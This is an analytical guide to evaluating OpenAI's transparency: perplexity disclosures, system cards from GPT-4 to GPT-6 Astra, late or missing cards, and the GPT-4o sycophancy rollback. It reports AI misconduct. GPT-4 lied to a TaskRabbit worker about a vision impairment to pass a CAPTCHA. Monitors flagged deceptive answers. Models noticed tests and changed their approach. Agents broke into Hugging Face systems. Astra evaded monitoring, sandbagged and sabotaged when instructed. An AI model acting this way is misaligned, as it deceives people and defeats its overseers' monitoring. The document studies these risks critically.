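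The figures show much less about how OpenAI built the models. They don't include size, data or training compute, and, as with the GPT-4 forecast, a reader can't work out the compute from the loss. Including GPT-3 might have helped by giving the graph one point with publicly known compute. OpenAI says it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they were trained on. It attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, but gives no amounts.

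The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. He also raises a concern about tokenizers. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 100 tokens and a model's total loss on it is 91, an average of 0.91. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 90 longer tokens and the total loss is still 91, the average rises to 1.01, although the model predicts the code just as well. An uncorrected change like this could make the graph look flatter after GPT-4 and hide real progress.

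Nobody outside OpenAI can check the scores. The Greek technology site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that they come from the company's internal code. An outsider would need that code and the base models, because the fine-tuned versions OpenAI sells make different predictions.

Microsoft is a partial exception. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that Microsoft had tested its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, with permission, and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. Another company can therefore run the test, but Microsoft ran it on its own model, not OpenAI's, and as OpenAI's largest outside partner it is hardly a neutral auditor. Suleyman suggested that companies with different tokenizers report loss per byte of text, which would remove the distortion in the example above. They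 would still need a test set that all of them could use and none had trained on.

Even accurate perplexity scores would leave out a lot. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about and doesn't capture the gains from reasoning. No one knows the irreducible loss, below which no model could go. Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* add that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. thezvi questions how much the breakthroughs in mathematics were due to lower perplexity, since everything about the models was improving at the same time.

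The publication does not change any checklist entries for the models up to GPT-5, because it came more than fifteen months after GPT-5's launch, outside the one-year window. It matters more for OpenAI's policy. In 2023 OpenAI had cited both competition and safety as reasons to withhold information. Pachocki now treated safety as a reason to publish, acknowledging that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judging shared safety measures more urgent. Altman and Brockman likewise wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they had published the scores despite their "competitive sensitivity".

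OpenAI released the scores to promote its proposal that AI companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other tests, that none of them would cross until they had met certain safety conditions. It could hardly ask rivals for their scores while withholding its own. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, concluded that they can't be that commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could publish GPT-4's training compute. Rivals would surely learn less from that than from the scores of its newest models, one of which is unreleased.

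The proposal would require companies, before they pass the first limit, to show that they can still monitor their models. To check this for OpenAI's models, an outsider would need to read the reasoning that the company has hidden from users since o1.

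## Reading a system card

More than half of the 98-page document on GPT-4 is a system card, which was OpenAI's longest account yet of a language model's risks. OpenAI published it on the same day it openly declined to explain how it had built the model. Later cards are longer, but a reader who wants to rely on one still has to work out which version of the model OpenAI tested and what result would have worried the company.

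### From the model card to GPT-4

The system card grew out of the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. A commercial face recognition system had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who later showed that such systems made more errors with darker-skinned women. Buyers had no document that could have warned them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to state a model's intended uses and to break down its test results by groups of people and combinations of groups.

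"Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for little technical disclosure. It allows for cases where a developer can't describe the training data, and it doesn't call for companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. OpenAI could have followed the paper's proposal closely for GPT-4 and still scored badly on the technical half of the checklist.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" used two examples, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, each with a single job. A general model has thousands of uses, and the harm it does also depends on the product around it, including who gets access and what the filters block. In April 2022 OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL-E 2 that covered the surrounding product as well as the model. Outside experts had examined DALL-E 2 for problems.

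In August 2022, seven months before GPT-4's launch, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts as red teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws. The GPT-4 Technical Report says that the red teamers who studied weapons finished some of their research several hours faster with GPT-4 than with a search engine. But the model's longer instructions were often vague or wrong, and the red teamers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI acknowledged that most of its experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected what they looked for.

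OpenAI also printed answers from an early version of GPT-4 next to those from the launch version. When a tester asked how to launder money without detection, the early version complied and the launch version refused. In another pair, the launch version still produced a thinly disguised antisemitic message. OpenAI said it had picked the examples by hand, so they don't show how often the safety training worked. It published few measurements, one of which showed GPT-4 scoring 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on an internal test of avoiding false statements.

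The best-known test in the card came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could earn money, set up copies of itself on rented computers, and so survive and spread without human help. It connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

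ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. But ARC did not have access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. It also couldn't fine-tune the versions it tested. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge this risk, but released GPT-4 anyway. GPT-4 gets 1 on the checklist for risk tests because OpenAI described its methods but measured little, and the most important outside test did not cover the final version.

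### What the later cards added

From GPT-4o on, OpenAI's main system cards also included ratings under the Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI rated o1 medium risk overall on the scale it used in 2024. The cards for o1 and o3 had sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and the findings of outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research.

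OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports over 5,000 hours of red teaming by more than 400 outside testers and experts. The card gives results on flattery, health advice and hidden instructions in web pages, among other topics, and some are unfavourable. GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content failures to be of low severity.

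With this many tests, a reader has to choose the one that fits their use. On prompts typical of ChatGPT users, with web browsing on, the share of factual claims that were false was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for o3. On public sets of open-ended questions, it made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its hallucination rate without web access was 40%, compared with 46% for o3. SimpleQA is the relevant test for anyone who wants exact facts from the model's memory.

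OpenAI's wording can also be stronger than its figures. It asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to compare anonymous answers from GPT-5 and o3 to questions about planning violent attacks. They judged GPT-5's answers safer 65.1% of the time, which OpenAI called a large effect. Its measure was Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

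OpenAI reports an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.61. By the usual convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The figure seems to come from comparing GPT-5's 65.1% win rate with o3's 34.9%, which is just the remainder. Two equally safe models would each win half the time, and comparing 65.1% with 50% gives an h of only 0.31. GPT-5 was still clearly safer in this test, but by less than OpenAI's description suggests.

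### Three claims from the GPT-5 card

The same five questions are useful for nearly any claim in a system card.

| Question | High rating in biology | Deceptive answers | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the testers measure? | Accuracy on questions about laboratory work and biological threats | Share of responses that a monitor flagged as deceptive | Length of software task that the model completes half the time |
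| Which version? | Several, including one trained not to refuse | Near-final version of the reasoning model | The reasoning model, without a date |
| What was the bar for concern? | Meaningful help to a novice in causing severe biological harm | None | Several dangerous abilities, but no particular time horizon |
| How uncertain was the result? | Ranges that OpenAI warns may be too narrow | Error rates from an internal dataset | 65 minutes to 4.5 hours |
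| Who could check it? | SecureBio, with its own tests | Only OpenAI | METR, and partly anyone with API access |

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, a rating that requires extra safeguards before release. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High, and that it mainly wanted to prepare for later updates that might.

All the models in OpenAI's comparison beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on a virology test, but none reached the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found GPT-5 and o3 about equally capable, with scores of 41.4% and 42.0% on its own virology test. Yet OpenAI didn't treat o3 as High when it launched in April 2025. It first used the rating that July, for ChatGPT agent, a version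 of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had become more cautious between April and August, so GPT-5's higher rating is not good evidence of a large jump in ability.

Testers often use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, to measure the most harm the model could do. In SecureBio's tests, this version of GPT-5 scored lower than the ordinary one on four of five question sets, and almost 11 percentage points lower on questions about human pathogens. The ordinary model had rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could raise scores only slightly, and the different training may have made the model less skilled. Results from a helpful-only version could therefore understate what the released model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

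OpenAI calculated its ranges of uncertainty by resampling the model's attempts at the same questions. As it warned, this leaves out much of the uncertainty that comes from having chosen those questions and not others. TroubleshootingBench, a new test built from scientists' unpublished procedures, has 156 questions, and GPT-5 beat o3 on it by one percentage point. If every question is simply right or wrong, a score near 36% has a 95% margin of about

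1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 156) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points either way. The margin is smaller when two models answer the same questions, but a lead of one point is still very weak evidence that GPT-5 is better at such work.

**Deceptive answers.** OpenAI used a monitor to read the models' hidden reasoning in a large set of conversations that resembled real use. The monitor looked for deception, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model had not done. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On an internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations (its recall). With these figures, a reader can estimate the true rate:

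deceptive share ≈ flagged share × precision / recall

This gives 2.0% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for o3, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

The monitor's precision depends on how common deception is in the data. If half of the internal dataset was deceptive, a precision of 81% would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about a fifth of the honest conversations. It can't have wrongly flagged that large a share in realistic traffic, where it flagged only 2.1% of all GPT-5's responses. The internal dataset may have been mostly honest, or its honest conversations may have been unusually hard to judge. OpenAI didn't say what share of the dataset was deceptive, so the monitor's precision in real use is unknown.

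The finding that GPT-5 deceives less often than o3 is more secure. If the two models were equally deceptive and false alarms were negligible, the monitor would have to miss nearly two thirds of GPT-5's deceptive responses while catching 84% of o3's. Test results that OpenAI added to the card in April 2026 make such a gap less likely, because they show GPT-5's reasoning was on average easier to monitor than o3's.

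Other tests in the card show bigger improvements. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and GPT-5 only 9%. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when an image was missing, so the test resembled its training. Apollo Research tested the models in situations designed to provoke deception and found a fall from 8% to 4%, much closer to the result from realistic conversations.

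None of these rates covers the fast model, which answers most questions in ChatGPT and has no hidden reasoning for a monitor to read. OpenAI also did not set a rate of deception that would have delayed the release, though it called the remaining cases "concerning".

**The time horizon.** METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5's reasoning model. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 15 minutes. Its estimate for o3 was an hour and a half, well inside GPT-5's 95% range of 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. In January 2026 METR re-measured GPT-5 with a revised set of tasks and got 3 hours and 34 minutes. That is 59% higher than the first estimate but still inside the range, so anyone who had quoted the whole range would not have needed to correct it.

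METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage AI development or replicate itself outside human control. It based this conclusion partly on the time horizon and partly on information from OpenAI, including an assurance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI published a useful summary of these assurances, but readers have to take them on trust. METR also pointed out that its tests came too late for some dangers, because a model capable of sabotage could have caused damage inside OpenAI before METR got access.

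GPT-5 gets 2 on the checklist for risk tests because OpenAI published measured results and methods, identified many of the versions and reported how well the safeguards worked. For example, SecureBio found that the model with its safeguards refused every prompt in the longer biology tests. The three claims show that a document can earn full marks on this checklist and still leave out figures a careful reader would want.

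### Tests on the wrong version

ARC's problem with GPT-4 came up again on 5 December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. OpenAI had run the Preparedness tests and the outside red teaming on a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from shortly before the end of development. It tested the released version only for some other risks, such as producing forbidden content. thezvi complained that the o1 system card was not really about o1. OpenAI said the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, so the earlier results still applied.

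OpenAI may well have been right about o1, since its base model hadn't changed. But late changes in training can matter a great deal. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model sycophantic. A company that relies on tests of an earlier version should at least repeat a few of those tests on the final version and publish any differences.

OpenAI was clearer about versions in the GPT-5 card. It gave dates for the two versions that SecureBio tested and said it had run its Preparedness tests at a higher verbosity setting than API customers could choose. It also warned that the scores for older models come from their latest versions. The figures for o3 in the GPT-5 card can therefore differ from those in o3's own card, and a reader who compares the two may mistake an update to o3 for a change in the test.

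OpenAI also updates system cards after publishing them, as it does the Safety Evaluations Hub. The April 2026 monitoring results appear on a page dated 7 August 2025, though OpenAI gave the new section its own date.

### Too little time to test

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that testers who once had months with a new model were now getting days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

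The dates in the cards give some support to the newspaper's account. Outside experts worked on versions of GPT-4 for months, while METR had three weeks with GPT-5. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5 from 13 and 26 July 2025, so it had at most 25 days with the first and 12 with the second before the launch. But the GPT-4 testing was less thorough than it sounds, because the experts spent most of that time on earlier versions. OpenAI did its own red teaming of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

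OpenAI's reply is convincing for fixed sets of questions, which a computer can run and mark overnight. It is less convincing for red teaming, where people need time to discover problems that nobody has written a test for and to understand strange results. METR's staff read GPT-5's reasoning and noticed that the model sometimes recognized that it was in a test and changed its approach. An automated monitor that checked 789 runs for deliberate underperformance found no clear evidence of it.

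### Results without a bar

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a published standard that allows a closer look at such reports than the checklist does. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organizations. For instance, developers should give a sample question, the exact model version tested, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and how much time they had to interpret the results before release. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a company could satisfy most of them by describing a poor test perfectly.

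*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. It graded each test separately, and the table shows the most criteria each company met, fully or partly, on any one test.

| Report | Criteria met for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
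| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Within a single card, OpenAI's reporting met 11 of 20 STREAM criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. Reed and colleagues had all helped to write STREAM, so they were grading the companies by their own standard, though they sent the companies their assessments for comment. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of the time, so the average report was probably worse.

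One of their examples shows how an omitted detail can mislead. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests that o3 was no more dangerous than o1 in this respect. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which had created the test, later used a harder format in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the difference because both models were close to the highest score it could usefully measure. OpenAI switched to the harder format for GPT-5 and explained the change in that model's card.

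None of the three reports stated concretely which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Without such a statement, a company can fit almost any result to the decision it wants to make. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a higher biology risk rating than o3 even though their scores were similar, and a reader can't tell whether slightly different scores would have changed either rating.

It is reasonable to object to rigid limits, because the science of these tests is young and a company bound to a number could end up ignoring better evidence. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only that companies publish in advance what evidence would indicate a substantially higher risk. Companies would remain free to change their minds later. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally. For GPT-5 it published one of them, the 36.4% that an expert at the 80th percentile scored on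 TroubleshootingBench, but it didn't explain how much weight that test had in the overall rating.

### The GPT-6 Astra overview

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the risks in a list of seven findings, which also opens the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model was the first that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework.

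OpenAI disclosed more about the reasons for this rating than it had for GPT-5's rating in biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, put the definition of the Critical level next to the evidence, so readers could judge the rating for themselves. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of attacking known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. So OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra also did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

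OpenAI disclosed less about Astra's training data than about GPT-5's. It named three broad categories of source for GPT-5, but for Astra it wrote only that it had used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, including to reduce personal information.

The focus of the risk disclosures has also shifted. Much of the GPT-4 card is about people misusing the model, while the Astra documents contain far more about the model taking unauthorized actions, including inside OpenAI. They include a section on safeguards during internal use. METR had said the GPT-5 tests came too late for that stage. The shift followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a simulation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra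 in none.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to clarify how this simulation related to Astra's training, and warned that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. It recorded the revision in a change log, along with later corrections to some health scores. The separate overview doesn't contain the warning, so people who read only the overview may trust the results too much.

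The seven-point overview includes one important piece of bad news that a company concerned only with its image would probably have left out. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

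This finding affects another item in the list, the simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely, because OpenAI monitors the models' actions as well as their reasoning, and Astra evaded monitoring mainly when instructed to. Still, the evidence about monitoring weakens the claim that Astra behaves better, whereas for GPT-5 it strengthened the claim that the model was less deceptive than o3. A reader needs to know what share of each model's misbehaviour the monitor catches before treating fewer flags as evidence of less misbehaviour.

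## Finding late and missing system cards

OpenAI usually publishes a model's system card by launch day, in time to help people who start using the model then. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it published two cards weeks or months late and seems to have launched two major models without one.

### Measuring the publication lag

The publication lag is the number of days from a model's first availability to outside users to the publication of its system card. To work it out:

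1. Find the first day on which people outside OpenAI could use the model. Previews for paying customers and access through the API both count, but access for invited testers doesn't.
2. Find the day on which OpenAI first published the card.
3. Count the days between the two.

For GPT-4o, the count from 13 May to 8 August 2024 is 87 days: 18 in May, 30 in June, 31 in July and 8 in August.

The card's date can be hard to establish because OpenAI revises cards after publishing them, often under the original date. A dated PDF or an archived copy is the best evidence. If neither is available, something written about the card when it came out can help. In *GPT-4o System Card*, a post of 9 August on the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman (2024) greeted the document with "At last", which fits OpenAI's date of 8 August. Websites that track changes to other pages can also help, but the changes they record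 don't always affect the card's content. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a revision of the GPT-5.5 card on 4 September 2026, but OpenAI had only replaced some links to other safety pages.

The table covers new language models and the agents OpenAI built on them, but not image or video generators. A negative lag means the card came out first.

| Launch | First outside use | Card published | Lag in days | Lag from another starting point |
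|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | About 35, from Microsoft's Bing chatbot |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | None known | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | −47, from the wide release of Advanced Voice |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 0 | – |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 0 | – |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | 23 January 2025 | 0 | – |
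| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 0 | – |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | 0, from access on the $20 plan |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 | About −7, from access on cheaper plans |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None; some results on 14 May | – | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | 117, from the announcement of o3 |
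| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 0 | – |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | – |

Twelve of the fourteen launches have a system card. Ten of those cards had no lag, and the other two raise the average to about nine days, though neither had a lag close to that.

The last column shows how much a system card's lateness depends on the definition of "launch". The fairest definition is first outside use, because early customers run the same risks as everyone else. General access is when most people first use a model, but this definition would let a company sell the model to its richest customers for weeks before a card was due. The announcement date is a worse choice. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, almost four months before customers could use it, and nobody needed a system card for a model that wasn't available.

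That rule is awkward for GPT-4, which reportedly ran Microsoft's Bing chatbot for about five weeks before its system card came out. The table counts from March because the model in Bing was Microsoft's product and wasn't called GPT-4.

### The two late cards

OpenAI made GPT-4o available to ChatGPT users on the day it announced the model. It published the model's Preparedness Framework ratings 87 days later, in August, in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). Under the rules printed with those ratings, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Until August, the public couldn't see the ratings that allowed OpenAI to deploy GPT-4o.

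At a summit in Seoul later in May, during those 87 days, OpenAI backed voluntary commitments that included sharing information about risk measures. On 18 July, three weeks before publishing the card for GPT-4o, it launched GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model that seems never to have had its own card.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained the delay publicly. Part of it was unavoidable once the company had decided to include findings from METR and Apollo Research, because, as Stein-Perlman noted, both groups tested GPT-4o only after its release. But OpenAI could have published its own findings on 13 May and added theirs in August.

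OpenAI has a partial defense for the timing of the GPT-4o card. GPT-4o can listen and speak, which raised new risks, and OpenAI held back the new voice mode while it worked on them. OpenAI's release notes date Advanced Voice to 24 September 2024, when Plus and Team subscribers got it, 47 days after the card, though a small group of subscribers had it from late July. For voice alone, the card could be called early, but text and images, which most people used GPT-4o for, had been available since May.

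Deep research is a tool that searches the web for many minutes and writes a long report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced it on 2 February for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI published the system card on 25 February. Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025) noted the same day that OpenAI was extending the tool to the $20 Plus plan, with ten queries a month.

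According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran its safety tests before it gave the tool to Pro users. If so, testing didn't cause the card's delay. The card came out when the tool reached the cheaper plan, which suggests that OpenAI regarded the wider release as the real launch and the Pro period as a kind of trial. But Pro users were paying customers, and some of the risks in the card applied to them from the start, including prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions that the model may follow.

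The 23-day delay matters more than it would for an ordinary product because deep research ran on an early version of o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, which didn't get its own card until 16 April. OpenAI rated deep research medium risk in all four categories, including cybersecurity and the ability to act autonomously. GPT-4.5, which came out two days after the deep research card, was rated only low in those two.

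### GPT-4.1

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers, along with two smaller versions called mini and nano. It published no system card. The next day, TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo, who said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card".

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for transparency and for describing safety tests. He acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't broken any law, since cards are voluntary. Adler was not a neutral observer, because a week earlier he and 11 other former employees had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, arguing that a for-profit OpenAI might cut corners on safety. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, argued that the improvements in GPT-4.1 made a report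 more necessary, because a more sophisticated model can pose a higher risk.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* compares the new model with seven others from the company. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests real software engineering tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 54.6%, a new high for OpenAI's released models. The next best was o3-mini with 49.3%, followed by o1 with 41.0%, GPT-4.5 with 38.0% and GPT-4o with 33.2%. But GPT-4.1 was well behind on problems that call for long reasoning. It scored 48.1% on a mathematics competition, compared with 87.3% for o3-mini, and also trailed o1 and o3-mini on difficult science questions.

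GPT-4.1 could also take in up to a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI recommended it for agents that carry out tasks on their own. In the launch post, OpenAI told developers that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API three months later because GPT-4.1 matched or beat it on many key tasks for much less money. Developers who made the switch were moving from GPT-4.5, which had a system card, to a model that had none.

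OpenAI gave a fuller answer on 14 May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a post by Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems. He wrote that GPT-4.1 "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model" and isn't more intelligent than o3. He concluded that its safety considerations were substantial but different from those of frontier models. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* quotes another part of the thread, where he said that GPT-4.1 performed as well as GPT-4o on the standard safety tests.

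The comparison with o3 was fair in May but wouldn't have worked on GPT-4.1's launch day, because OpenAI released o3 two days later. Until then, customers could use only an early version of o3, inside deep research. That week OpenAI did publish a full card for o3 and o4-mini, and concluded that neither model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Since o4-mini was cheaper than o3 and weaker on most tasks, a model that wasn't OpenAI's best could evidently get a card if it came out alongside the best one.

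Heidecke's more convincing point is the parity with GPT-4o. Most of the complaint, though, was that OpenAI had not published such numbers. If it had measured this before the launch, as its release notes suggest, it could have included them in the 14 April launch post with little extra work.

### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On the day it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with test results for many of its models, including GPT-4.1. OpenAI explained there that system cards describe safety results at launch, while the hub lets it share results on an ongoing basis. Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that OpenAI intended to update the hub with "major model updates".

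The hub covers harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and the instruction hierarchy, which is the order of priority a model should follow when instructions from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. A reader can compare several models on the same test without opening several cards. This is useful because an older model's scores sometimes change from one card to the next.

But OpenAI chooses what goes in the hub. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes the company's announcement, which called the results "a subset" of its safety evaluations. The hub doesn't include the Preparedness tests for severe risks or any findings by outside testers. For GPT-4.1, those results would have answered Woodside's point about higher risk. GPT-4.1 gets a 1 for risk tests on the checklist because of the hub, thirty days late, but the hub doesn't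 make up for the missing card.

### Turbo, pro and mini models

GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, is the other major model in the table without a card. It was faster than the original GPT-4 and could read much longer texts, for a third of the input price, as the price lists in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* show. Later evidence suggests that no card exists, though this is difficult to prove. When OpenAI introduced the GPT-4o card, it wrote that it had built on its safety work for GPT-4 and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, but didn't mention Turbo.

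A new version of GPT-4 with only small changes could reasonably rely on the existing GPT-4 card. OpenAI could have argued this for Turbo, but the argument is weaker there, because a longer input gives users more room for jailbreaks that depend on long prompts, and because nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had retrained the model.

Sharing a card is easier to justify for the "pro" models, which spend more computing power on each answer. o3-pro, for example, shared o3's card. But when OpenAI launched o3-pro on 10 June 2025, it reported that o3-pro beat o3 on mathematics, science and coding, and that expert reviewers preferred its answers in every category. If extra computing power makes a model better at chemistry, it may also make the model better at helping with dangerous chemistry.

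OpenAI later accepted this to some extent. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it generally treats GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but that it tested Pro separately where the extra computing "could materially impact the relevant risks". This is a sensible compromise, whereas for o3-pro OpenAI only assured readers that the model was the same.

### Updates without a card

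OpenAI also changes models after launch without renaming them. It updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 12 August 2024, four days after publishing the model's system card. The release notes described the change as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and "not a new frontier-class model". OpenAI said it would have liked to explain how the answers differed but didn't yet have a good way to measure that. In January 2025 another update moved the end of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and raised its scores on several tests, so the model was by then noticeably different from the one described in the card.

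The April 2025 update showed what could go wrong. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April. The release notes mentioned better use of memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Users found that the updated model flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, admits that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

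Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In a short explanation posted that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and mentioned that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

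The longer post is one of the more informative things OpenAI published about its training in these years. During reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. Each change in the update had looked good when tested alone, but OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

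The checks before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- The automated tests looked fine, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, without naming flattery as the trouble. OpenAI gave more weight to the users and launched.

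A system card probably wouldn't have prevented this. OpenAI had no sycophancy results to put in one, and good scores on other tests might have made the update look safer than it was. But a card that listed everything OpenAI tested for would have shown outsiders that it hadn't tested for sycophancy, which people inside and outside the company had worried about for some time.

OpenAI said in the post that it writes system cards "for big new launches". This rule excluded all five major updates it had made to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. OpenAI then conceded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates in advance or as they happened, and to explain their known limitations.

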